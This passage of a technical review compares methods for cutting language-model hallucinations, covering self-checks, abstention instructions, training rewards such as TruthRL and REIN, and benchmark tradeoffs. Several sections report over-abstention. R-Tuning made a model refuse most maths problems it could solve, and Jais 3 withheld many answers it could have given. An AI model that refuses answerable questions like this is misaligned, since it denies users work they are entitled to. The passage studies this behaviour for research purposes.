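One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was not comfortable using the phone, but the text gives no answer. The method reconstructed the question from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but its version asked who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which invites an answer based on a stereotype. The numerical comparison missed this small change, but the guard model detected it.

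Trace Inversion made the best decisions in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. With gpt-oss-120b, 76% of its decisions were right, compared with 65% for the best of five other methods. Its advantage was largest on sets that included unanswerable questions. The comparison didn't include a model that always answers, whose score would equal its accuracy, which can be high on an easy test.

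The method seems less suited to facts the model never learned. A model asked for a stranger's birthday can reason about that birthday and still invent the date, and the reconstructed question will match the original. The results partly fit this concern. The method lost in three combinations, all involving MMLU or Knowledge Crosswords, which depend heavily on knowledge, but it won in the other five combinations involving those datasets. It also needs several requests per question, and it isn't purely a self-check because it uses a guard model.

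### Planning the check first

In *HalluClean*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) tried to improve critique by giving it more structure. Given a question and an answer, the model plans how to check the answer, follows the plan step by step, and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination. If it does, the model uses its analysis to rewrite the answer.

With GPT-3.5 on general questions, the procedure removed 72.5% of the hallucinations, compared with 20.5% when the model just looked for errors and fixed them. But it was much less successful at replacing them with correct answers. Only 25.5% of the hallucinations turned into an acceptable correction, meaning a text sufficiently similar to a reference answer. In the other cases where the hallucination disappeared, the new answer was presumably vague, incomplete or worded very differently.

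The model mattered more than the structure. Simply asking DeepSeek-R1 to find and fix errors gave acceptable corrections for 45.5% of the hallucinations, more than HalluClean achieved with either GPT-3.5 or DeepSeek-V3.

The structured check also raised many false alarms. Zhao and Zhang report its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. If half the test answers were hallucinated, which fits the published figures, the two scores imply that GPT-3.5 caught about 70% of the hallucinations but also flagged about 37% of the sound answers. When simply asked for a verdict, it caught only about 20% of the hallucinations but flagged just 2% of the sound answers. So the structured check made the model much more likely to flag answers in general, as well as somewhat better at telling good answers from bad.

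### Instructions to abstain

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence telling the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. The model still has to do the checking, and the result depends on how much evidence it requires before answering.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with an automatic gate. The gate combines three signals, each between 0 and 1: how far three sampled answers agree ($A$), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded ($P$), and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text ($C$). The system abstains if

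$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55.$$

The main test had 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results for four of the kinds. The last three rows count the questions it answered when it should have abstained.

| Questions (ten of each) | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the text: answered correctly | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Two sources that conflict: answered anyway | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
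| Related text without the answer: answered anyway | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pressure to answer: answered anyway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate failed on conflicting sources because the model picked one source and stuck with it. Semantic entropy misses repeated errors for the same reason. For such answers, Hintsanen reports values of at least 0.67 for $A$, 0.46 for $P$ and 0.26 for $C$. Even at these minimums, the formula gives 0.54, just below the cut-off, so the gate lets the answer through.

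With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each refused one of ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true refusal rate could be from under 1% to over 40%. The questions were also easy, because the answers were in the supplied text. When a model has to rely on memory, the same kind of instruction can have a far bigger effect, as it did on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in the closed-book experiments described earlier.

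Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is enough on its own, but the main results support this only for the weakest model, GPT-3.5. For the other two models, combining the instruction and the gate gave exactly the same overall scores as the instruction alone and took about 22 requests per question.

The gate did better in a second test, which used 100 questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-3.5 obeyed the instruction on 62 questions, while the gate blocked all 100. Without a text, $C$ is zero, so even a perfectly consistent answer gets through only if $P$ is at least 0.35. The test therefore shows that the gate is strict, but not that it can detect what the model knows.

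### Independence from the draft and new information

The checks that work best keep the model from relying on its draft. In Huang and colleagues' tests, three copies of GPT-3.5 that read and criticised each other's solutions over two rounds reached 83.0% on the maths problems. A majority vote over the same number of answers, nine, reached 88.2%. Those nine answers were produced separately, so an error in one couldn't influence the others. Hiding the draft improved Chain-of-Verification for the same reason, and Trace Inversion applies the idea in reverse by hiding the question.

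But a check that is independent of the draft still relies on the same model. To catch a false belief that the model repeats every time, the check needs information that the draft didn't use.

The information needed to correct an answer is sometimes already in the model's weights. A model may list Hillary Clinton among people born in New York and still answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born, so a specific question can correct the draft. On a set of questions with several answers each, Chain-of-Verification raised the share of correct answers the model found from 38% to 46%, and fewer of its answers were wrong.

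Outside evidence can make these checks more accurate. When Zhao and Zhang gave HalluClean background knowledge about each question, its accuracy at spotting hallucinations rose from 66.5% to 82.3%. Under the same assumption as before, it still caught a little over 70% of the hallucinations, but it wrongly flagged only about 8% of the sound answers instead of 37%, so the evidence helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Similarly, when Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's passages with Wikipedia instead of with other samples, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

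The evidence has to be new, though. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version of Chain-of-Verification that uses the same retrieved documents to draft an answer and to answer the questions that check it. If those documents are wrong or incomplete, the first round of checks will have the same problem. The system looks for more documents only when its confidence in a check is low, so it won't look for more when it is confident but wrong.

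If a model never learned a fact, checking its own answer can at best lead it to abstain. A check that compares several sampled answers will do so only if those answers differ.

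## Training models to reflect and to say "I don't know"

Most of the self-checks described so far use a model without further training. Training can instead reward a model for abstaining when it has no better answer. The main difficulty is to avoid teaching it to abstain on everything.

### Showing a model when to abstain

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to abstain. In the version that *TruthRL* uses as a comparison, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model to reproduce the reference answers.

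R-Tuning removed many errors but also many correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four sets of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 61% to 11% and correct ones from 23% to 10%. The result was much worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model that had solved 83% of the problems before R-Tuning abstained on 91% afterwards and solved 2%. The training examples were factual questions, so the model seems to have learned to say "I don't know" far too generally. Supervised examples also don't specify how bad a needless abstention is, whereas a reward can.

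### Changing only the reward for abstaining

TruthRL is a reinforcement-learning method that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers also trained the same models on the same questions with a right-or-wrong reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Only the reward for abstaining differed, so the comparison directly tests whether the right-or-wrong reward makes a model guess.

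For each question, the training software samples a group of responses and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The adjustment for response $i$, with reward $r_i$, depends on its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a group has two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both get −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, they get 0 and −1, which gives them advantages of 1 and −1 and makes abstaining more probable. If the other response had been correct, the abstention would have been below average. The same reward of zero can therefore encourage or discourage abstaining, depending on how well the model does on that question.

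The table shows the average percentages of correct, wrong and abstained responses on the four sets of factual questions, when the models had no documents to consult.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

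The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention and raised errors by about 10 points in both models. It also produced the most correct answers. But compared with the three-way reward, it led Llama to answer an extra 48.5% of the questions and raised its accuracy by only 5.7 points, so about one in eight of the extra answers was right. For Qwen, it was about one in seven.

This is strong evidence that right-or-wrong rewards cause guessing in models of this size. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an earlier experiment of their own that supports the same conclusion. Three models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights all did better on a score that penalises errors when they were trained with a penalty for wrong answers rather than a right-or-wrong reward.

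The reward for abstaining also sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The model does better by answering if this exceeds the reward for abstaining, $s$, which happens when $p > (1+s)/2$. The researchers tried three values of $s$ with Llama on CRAG, the question set they used for training, this time supplying documents.

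| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining works best, but they measured this by the net score, which also values an abstention at zero. For a user who values an abstention at half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward therefore depends on how bad errors and abstentions are for the user.

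In another variant, the model received a reward of 1 for abstaining on the questions it had failed 256 times before training. This lowered the net score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. The researchers attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's abilities kept changing.

### How REIN rewards reflection

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, avoid fixed labels by testing what the model can do at every training step. They also reward the reflection itself, which TruthRL does not. A response in REIN has three parts:

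1. In the thinking part, the model works on the question and reaches a draft answer.
2. In the reflection part, it judges whether the draft is correct, wrong or uncertain.
3. In the answer part, it gives a final answer, which may differ from the draft or be "I don't know".

For each question, the software samples 16 responses and checks them against the reference answer. A reflection earns 1 if it judges the draft correctly and −1 if it doesn't; a verdict of "uncertain" counts as "wrong". The reward for abstaining depends on all 16 responses. If at least one final answer is correct, each correct answer earns 1 and each abstention earns −1. If none is correct, each abstention earns 1. Wrong final answers earn 0 under this rule either way.

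The total reward weights accuracy by 8, the reflection by 2 and the abstention rule by 4. (Well-formed responses also earn points for their format, which are left out here because they are the same for all of them.)

In one of the paper's examples, a shop with 120 apples sells a third in the morning and a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. This leaves 80 apples after the morning and 60 at the end. A model that takes a quarter of the original 120 for the afternoon sales gets 50 instead. The table shows what several possible responses would earn for accuracy, reflection and the abstention rule, assuming an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

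| Draft | Reflection | Final answer | At least one of 16 correct | None of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | "correct" | 60 | 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 | – |
| 50 | "wrong" | 60 | 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 | – |
| 50 | "wrong" | "I don't know" | 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 50 | "wrong" | 50 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 50 | "correct" | 50 | 0 − 2 + 0 = −2 | 0 − 2 + 0 = −2 |

If no response reaches 60, the best option is to doubt the draft and abstain. If even one does, abstaining earns less than calling the draft wrong and submitting it anyway, which is an odd effect of a rule meant to discourage abstention on problems the model can solve.

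The rule also treats a single lucky success as evidence that the model can solve a problem. If each response has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance that all 16 fail is $(1-p)^{16}$. With $p$ at 10%, this is about 19%, so the rule would penalise abstaining in most groups, even though the model nearly always gets the question wrong. On a four-option multiple-choice test, blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 99% of groups. But 16 guesses at an unknown birthday would all be wrong 96% of the time, so the rule seems well suited to arbitrary facts.

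However, Huang and colleagues trained only on GSM8K. They began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the format. They then used reinforcement learning, mentioning "I don't know" as an option in the prompt during the first phase but not the second. The trained model writes a single response and has to judge from that alone whether to abstain.

### What the reflection reward adds

The paper's main measure of hallucination is the share of wrong drafts that the model marks as correct when it reflects. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, this share fell from 41.0% in the base model to 18.9% with the reflection reward, and to 11.0% with the abstention reward added, at 93.8% coverage. This share doesn't measure how many wrong answers reach the user. The table gives both figures, along with the results of training on accuracy and format alone.

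| Rewards | Wrong drafts endorsed | Correct | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.0% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy and format | 28.0% | 84.6% | 15.2% | 99.8% |
| + reflection | 19.0% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 100% |
| + abstention | 20.0% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| + reflection and abstention | 11.0% | 85.0% | 8.8% | 93.8% |

Training on accuracy and format had already reduced false endorsement to 28.0%, so the new rewards account for a little over half of the total improvement. The abstention reward cut wrong answers from 15.2% to 9.2% with almost no loss of correct ones. The reflection reward made the model's verdicts on its drafts more honest but lowered the error rate by only 0.4 points, with or without the abstention reward.

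On 3,220 questions from four test sets, the trained Qwen model wrote 747 wrong drafts. It corrected 82 of them, abstained on 210 and still gave a wrong answer to 455. In its reflections, the model endorsed at most 15% of the wrong drafts on any test set, or at most about 112 in total. So in at least 340 of the 455 cases, it gave a wrong final answer even though it had not called the draft correct. In one example, the model solves $x^2 - 4 = 0$ and gives only 2 in its draft. It writes "Wrong" in its reflection and points out the missing root, but its final answer is still 2.

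Such a reflection can still be useful if software reads it. When Huang and colleagues used the verdict to rank GSM8K answers, it placed a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, slightly better than semantic entropy with 16 samples. On MATH, which has harder problems, the two methods did about equally well. The verdict comes with the answer, so this check takes far less compute than sampling 16 times.

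Of 2,454 correct drafts, the trained model changed 22 to wrong answers and abstained on 33, a better record than untrained critique usually achieves. But more reflection wasn't better overall. Using three nested rounds instead of one lowered false endorsement on GSM8K from 11% to 6%, but it also lowered correct answers from 85.0% to 77.9%.

All four main test sets cover mathematics or commonsense reasoning, not recall of rare facts, so the results provide little evidence about whether REIN would stop a model from inventing a birthday. REIN also did better in a supplementary comparison on the trivia set TriviaQA, but that comparison didn't measure false endorsement. The paper also gives identical baseline scores for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model on every test. This looks like a copying error, so the reported gains for the DeepSeek model are unreliable.

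### Training a separate answer selector

Another option is to let the model answer every question and train a second component to decide which answers the user sees. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on factual questions, using Qwen3-14B with its thinking turned off.

They scored both approaches with an adjustable threshold, $\tau$. A correct answer scores $1 - \tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$ and an abstention scores 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score of an answer is $p - \tau$, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores $-0.85$.

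The simplest filter prompted the original model to say whether its answer was true, then converted the result into a probability calibrated on 500 other questions. The trained selector was a modified copy of the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. All training and calibration used TriviaQA, while NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions.

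| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
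| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector was clearly better than the filter. Per 100 questions, it released about 26 correct answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones, while the filter released 16 correct and 5 wrong. Adjusting the filter's cut-off could not be expected to add correct answers without also adding errors.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain much more often, but the researchers couldn't tell which of their four training variants was best, because the results changed from one run to the next. The comparison with the selector isn't quite fair, because they trained the reinforcement-learning models on only 504 questions to save time, and the selector on 2,000. Even so, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs.

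Comparing responses within a group may be part of the problem. Suppose a group contains one right answer, three wrong answers and no abstentions. At a threshold of 0.65, the right answer gets a reward of 0.35 and the wrong ones get −0.65. At 0.85, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85. In both cases the right answer is 0.75 above the group's average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the larger penalty has no effect. It can influence training only if at least one response in the group abstains. A model that never abstains therefore has little chance of discovering that abstaining can bring a higher reward than answering. REIN's first phase, in which the prompt offers "I don't know" as an option, probably helps.

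### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. Training can reward stated confidence without encouraging bluffing by using a proper scoring rule, under which the expected reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds such a rule to the usual reward for accuracy. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

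$$r = z - (c - z)^2.$$

If the answer's true probability of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (c - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only if $c = p$, so the model scores best on a given answer by stating its actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

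Not every proper scoring rule has that second property. A method called Rewarding Doubt, as *TruthRL* summarises it, gives a reward of $\log c$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. An answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% then has an expected reward of −0.61, while an absurd answer with a 1% chance and a stated confidence of 1% gets −0.06. If the same reward also shaped the choice of answer, the model could score well by giving answers that are almost certainly wrong and stating very low confidence. The rule avoids this problem only if the answer is fixed or something else rewards accuracy.

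Confidence rewards also don't teach a model to abstain. Under the formula from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, guessing a random birthday with an honest confidence of 1 in 365 still has a slightly positive expected reward. The model therefore still gives an invented date, and the reader has to check the stated confidence. But the same model can serve a quiz app that accepts 30% confidence and a clinic that requires 95%, whereas TruthRL's training fixes the confidence above which answering earns more reward than abstaining.

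### Blanket refusal and new subjects

Poor grading can make a model abstain on almost every question. When the TruthRL researchers replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions. But its net score was −3.6, so it must have answered almost none correctly and abstained on about 96%. The program probably rejected too many correct answers, so the model earned more reward on average by abstaining than by answering.

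Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses by hand, with help from ChatGPT, and judged that 40 of those that exact text matching had marked wrong were right. They chose the sample for variety, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. Correcting the labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. But the same text matching supplied the rewards during training, so faulty grading may have caused some of the abstentions.

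These methods can also transfer poorly to new questions. On NQ-Open, every method that Terven and colleagues tested scored below a program that always abstains. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, placing a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. But its probabilities were too high. It released only answers it rated at least 65% likely to be right, and 43% of them were wrong. A company would need to recalibrate such a selector with graded questions from its own field.

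TruthRL transferred better. A model trained on CRAG's factual questions abstained on 2.7% of the GSM8K problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Unlike the model trained with R-Tuning, it had evidently not learned to refuse every unfamiliar question. But without documents, Qwen still had a net score slightly below zero on two of the three new sets of factual questions. A model trained with REIN on school maths made fewer errors on the harder MATH problems but still answered 33% of them wrongly.

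### Abstention that depends on the thinking mode

A model might also learn "I don't know" as a matter of style, as the usual way to end a certain kind of text, whether or not it knows the answer. The results of *Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team's report on six open models built for Arabic speakers, raise this possibility. The models range from 0.9 to 375 billion weights and have a high and a low thinking setting.

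The team tested the six models on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 questions about obscure facts. With high-effort thinking, the models abstained on 80–94% of the English questions they didn't answer correctly, and on 68–84% in an Arabic translation. The median for the other open models was 4% in English and 5% in Arabic. With low-effort thinking, which skips the written reasoning, the Jais 3 models abstained on under 3% in both languages. Many earlier models showed the opposite pattern, guessing more when they thought longer.

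Caution left the largest model with an F-score of 5.5 in English, compared with 55 for a Qwen model of similar size. The F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. Under SimpleQA's usual formula, the published figures imply that the model gave about 30 correct answers and 63 wrong ones, and abstained 907 times. About two thirds of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. With low-effort thinking, its F-score rose to a level that implies at least 54 correct answers, so the model had withheld a good number of answers that it could produce.

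The Jais Team did not isolate the cause. The reinforcement learning rewarded maths, code, following instructions and Arabic grammar, but not abstaining. The behaviour may come from earlier training data in which an agent searches Wikipedia for facts the model had got wrong. The model may have learned to notice gaps in its knowledge while thinking, or only that long reasoning about an obscure fact tends to end in an abstention. At low effort on AA-Omniscience, the models still abstained on 22–62% of the questions they didn't get right, which is some evidence against a simple switch between modes.

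Checking whether models abstain mainly on questions they can't answer would help to separate these explanations. In TruthRL, Llama abstained on 24% of all CRAG questions but on 84.5% of those that almost no method could answer. For REIN, about 80% of the abstentions were on questions that the model also failed in 64 further attempts. Both results suggest that the models had learned more than just to say "I don't know". Nobody has published the same test for Jais 3, but its weights are public, so other researchers could turn thinking down and check how many of the withheld answers were right.

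## The cost of fewer hallucinations in useful answers

If the largest Jais 3 model had abstained less, it would have given more correct answers but also made more errors. That would be an improvement only if the benefit of the extra correct answers outweighed the harm of the extra errors.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

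$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The table shows the resulting threshold for four penalties, along with the expected scores of three answers.

| Cost of an error, $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
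| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to C. K. Chow, who analyzed in 1970 how recognition systems should trade errors against rejections, the cases they decline to classify.

The same arithmetic can compare two versions of a system. On the invented test at the start of this report, the more cautious model gave 8 fewer wrong answers than the original but 12 fewer correct ones. That is an improvement only if $8L > 12$, so the penalty $L$ for each wrong answer must be more than 1.5 points. In general, the break-even penalty is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of errors avoided.

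No single value of $L$ suits every question, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" from GPT-5, a description of an investment fund from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from DeepSeek. All three were wrong, but a made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot.

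### What a simple check costs

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues measured this tradeoff by running their two-sample check on SimpleQA with four frontier models at default settings. Each model answered a question twice, then checked in a third request whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

The researchers published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 per error. The error rate is the accuracy minus that score. The table shows the results without the check, then with it.

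| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Errors avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 3.3 |

Even for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the least favourable ratio, the check is worth using if an error costs more than about 0.53 points. For GPT-5 the break-even penalty is about 0.23. (Claude's ratio is the least certain. The published scores have only two decimals, so its loss of 3 points could be anything from 2 to 4.)

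There is a simple reason why the check removes more errors than correct answers. If two answers to a question with one right answer differ, at most one of them is right. Neither has a better claim than the other, so on average the first is right at most half the time. At any penalty of 1 or more, withholding it therefore can't lower the expected score. In practice, about a third of the answers the check withheld from Gemini 3 Pro were right, and about a fifth of those it withheld from GPT-5. (The argument assumes that the model judges consistency correctly, and it doesn't cover cases where one of the two responses is an abstention.)

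The same reasoning suggests why Gemini 3 Pro lost more accuracy per error avoided. The 10 points of accuracy it lost must come mostly from questions where its first answer was right and its second was wrong. The order of the answers is arbitrary, so there should be about as many questions where the first was wrong and the second right. If so, the model could get roughly half of the 19 points of avoided errors right on another try. Many of its errors came from unreliable recall of facts it had learned, so abstaining loses more correct answers for each error avoided.

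Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, already abstained on a third of the questions, and the check missed two thirds of its errors. In those cases, the model seems to have given the same wrong answer twice, which comparing samples cannot detect.

Kalai and colleagues warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison between models, because they didn't tune the settings or equalise the costs. The check also takes three requests instead of one. SimpleQA questions have short answers that are easy to compare, so the ratios may not hold for a legal memo or a biography.

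### Telling a model what an error costs

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. Most tests use closed rubrics, which leave it out.

In their experiment, the added text offered partial credit for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, an error earned 0 and an abstention earned $t = L/(1+L)$. For $L = 3$, abstaining earned 0.75, so answering was better only if the answer had more than a 75% chance of being right. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for errors, because subtracting 0.75 from every score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3. For $L = 0$, they told the model to make its best guess because only correct answers would count.

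The next table shows accuracy and net score (correct minus wrong answers, so $L = 1$) under both kinds of rubric, again first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, closed rubric | Net score, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
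| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's net score, even without a check. Grok 4 gained 20 points, about as much as it gained from the check under a closed rubric. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained considerably more from the check than from stating the rule. Every model got its best net score when both were used.

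With open rubrics, the check helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The argument about differing answers predicts this for penalties of 1 or more. At zero, the check helped because the researchers changed the procedure. Abstaining is pointless when only correct answers count, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers. An open rubric makes this switch possible because the system can read in the question whether abstaining earns anything. A developer who compared versions by these scores would therefore adopt the check.

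That is a good argument for open rubrics, but the result at zero is less impressive than it sounds. A developer who only wants ordinary accuracy could also have the model pick the better of two answers, without changing the test.

Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than the 0 that a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the models had in effect been told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. A calibrated model that followed this rule would have averaged above zero, since every answer it gave would have had a positive expected score.

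In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but they were too confident in the answers they still gave. A company that tells a model to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore can't assume that 90% of the answers will be right, and would need to measure how many are.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the important limitation that users rarely state a confidence threshold. In this respect, a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use. They suggest that closed tests with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though assessing the harms is difficult. This limitation matters less for commercial software, where a developer can set a threshold for all users in the system prompt.

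### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can improve its score by learning more facts as well as by being more cautious. AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and guess rate alongside the net score, which helps readers tell the two apart. The table compares three models on version 1.1 in November 2026. Where an exact figure isn't public, the table gives the limits implied by the published ranking or minimum.

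| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | below 79% | above 12% | 59% | below 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | 4% | at least 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, according to Artificial Analysis. But its guess rate, the share of questions it answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, is more than half. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with a guess rate of 59%. Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a guess rate of 4%, the same as Carbon's. So two of the most knowledgeable models guess at most of what they don't know, while Google's models almost always abstain or give a partial answer.

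Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon as hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions. This is the guess rate, a percentage of the responses that weren't correct rather than of all responses. Voss also places Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so at most 55% of its responses weren't correct. Carbon therefore hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%).

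Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With $L = 1$, Fable 5.2 has the highest net score. If Carbon answered only the minimum 45% correctly, it would give 34 fewer correct answers than Fable per 100 questions and about 10 fewer wrong ones. Carbon would then be better only if the penalty were more than about 3.5 points. If its true accuracy is higher, the break-even penalty is lower. This comparison uses the models without added instructions or checks, which could make Fable more cautious.

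Some very small models rarely guess, so a low guess rate is little evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has a guess rate of 8% on version 1.1, well below those of the two most accurate models. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate Artificial Analysis measured, 1%. One possible explanation is that abstaining correctly is harder for a model that knows part of a subject. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

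Larger models can also score worse than smaller ones. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. The best model also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so an overall ranking may not identify the best model for a particular job.

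The tradeoff has become less severe since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive net score, so a program that always abstained would have matched or beaten the other 36. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy. By spring 2026, the best score on the same version was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by September it was 44. Version 1.1 has harder questions and a top score of 67, though scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Caution alone can't produce such a score, because the net score can never exceed accuracy.

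The results from spring 2026 also show how much guessing can lower a model's net score. GPT-5.5 had a record accuracy of 57% but a net score of only 20, according to Artificial Analysis, because it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 and an accuracy of at most 56%, so it answered at most about 23% wrongly.

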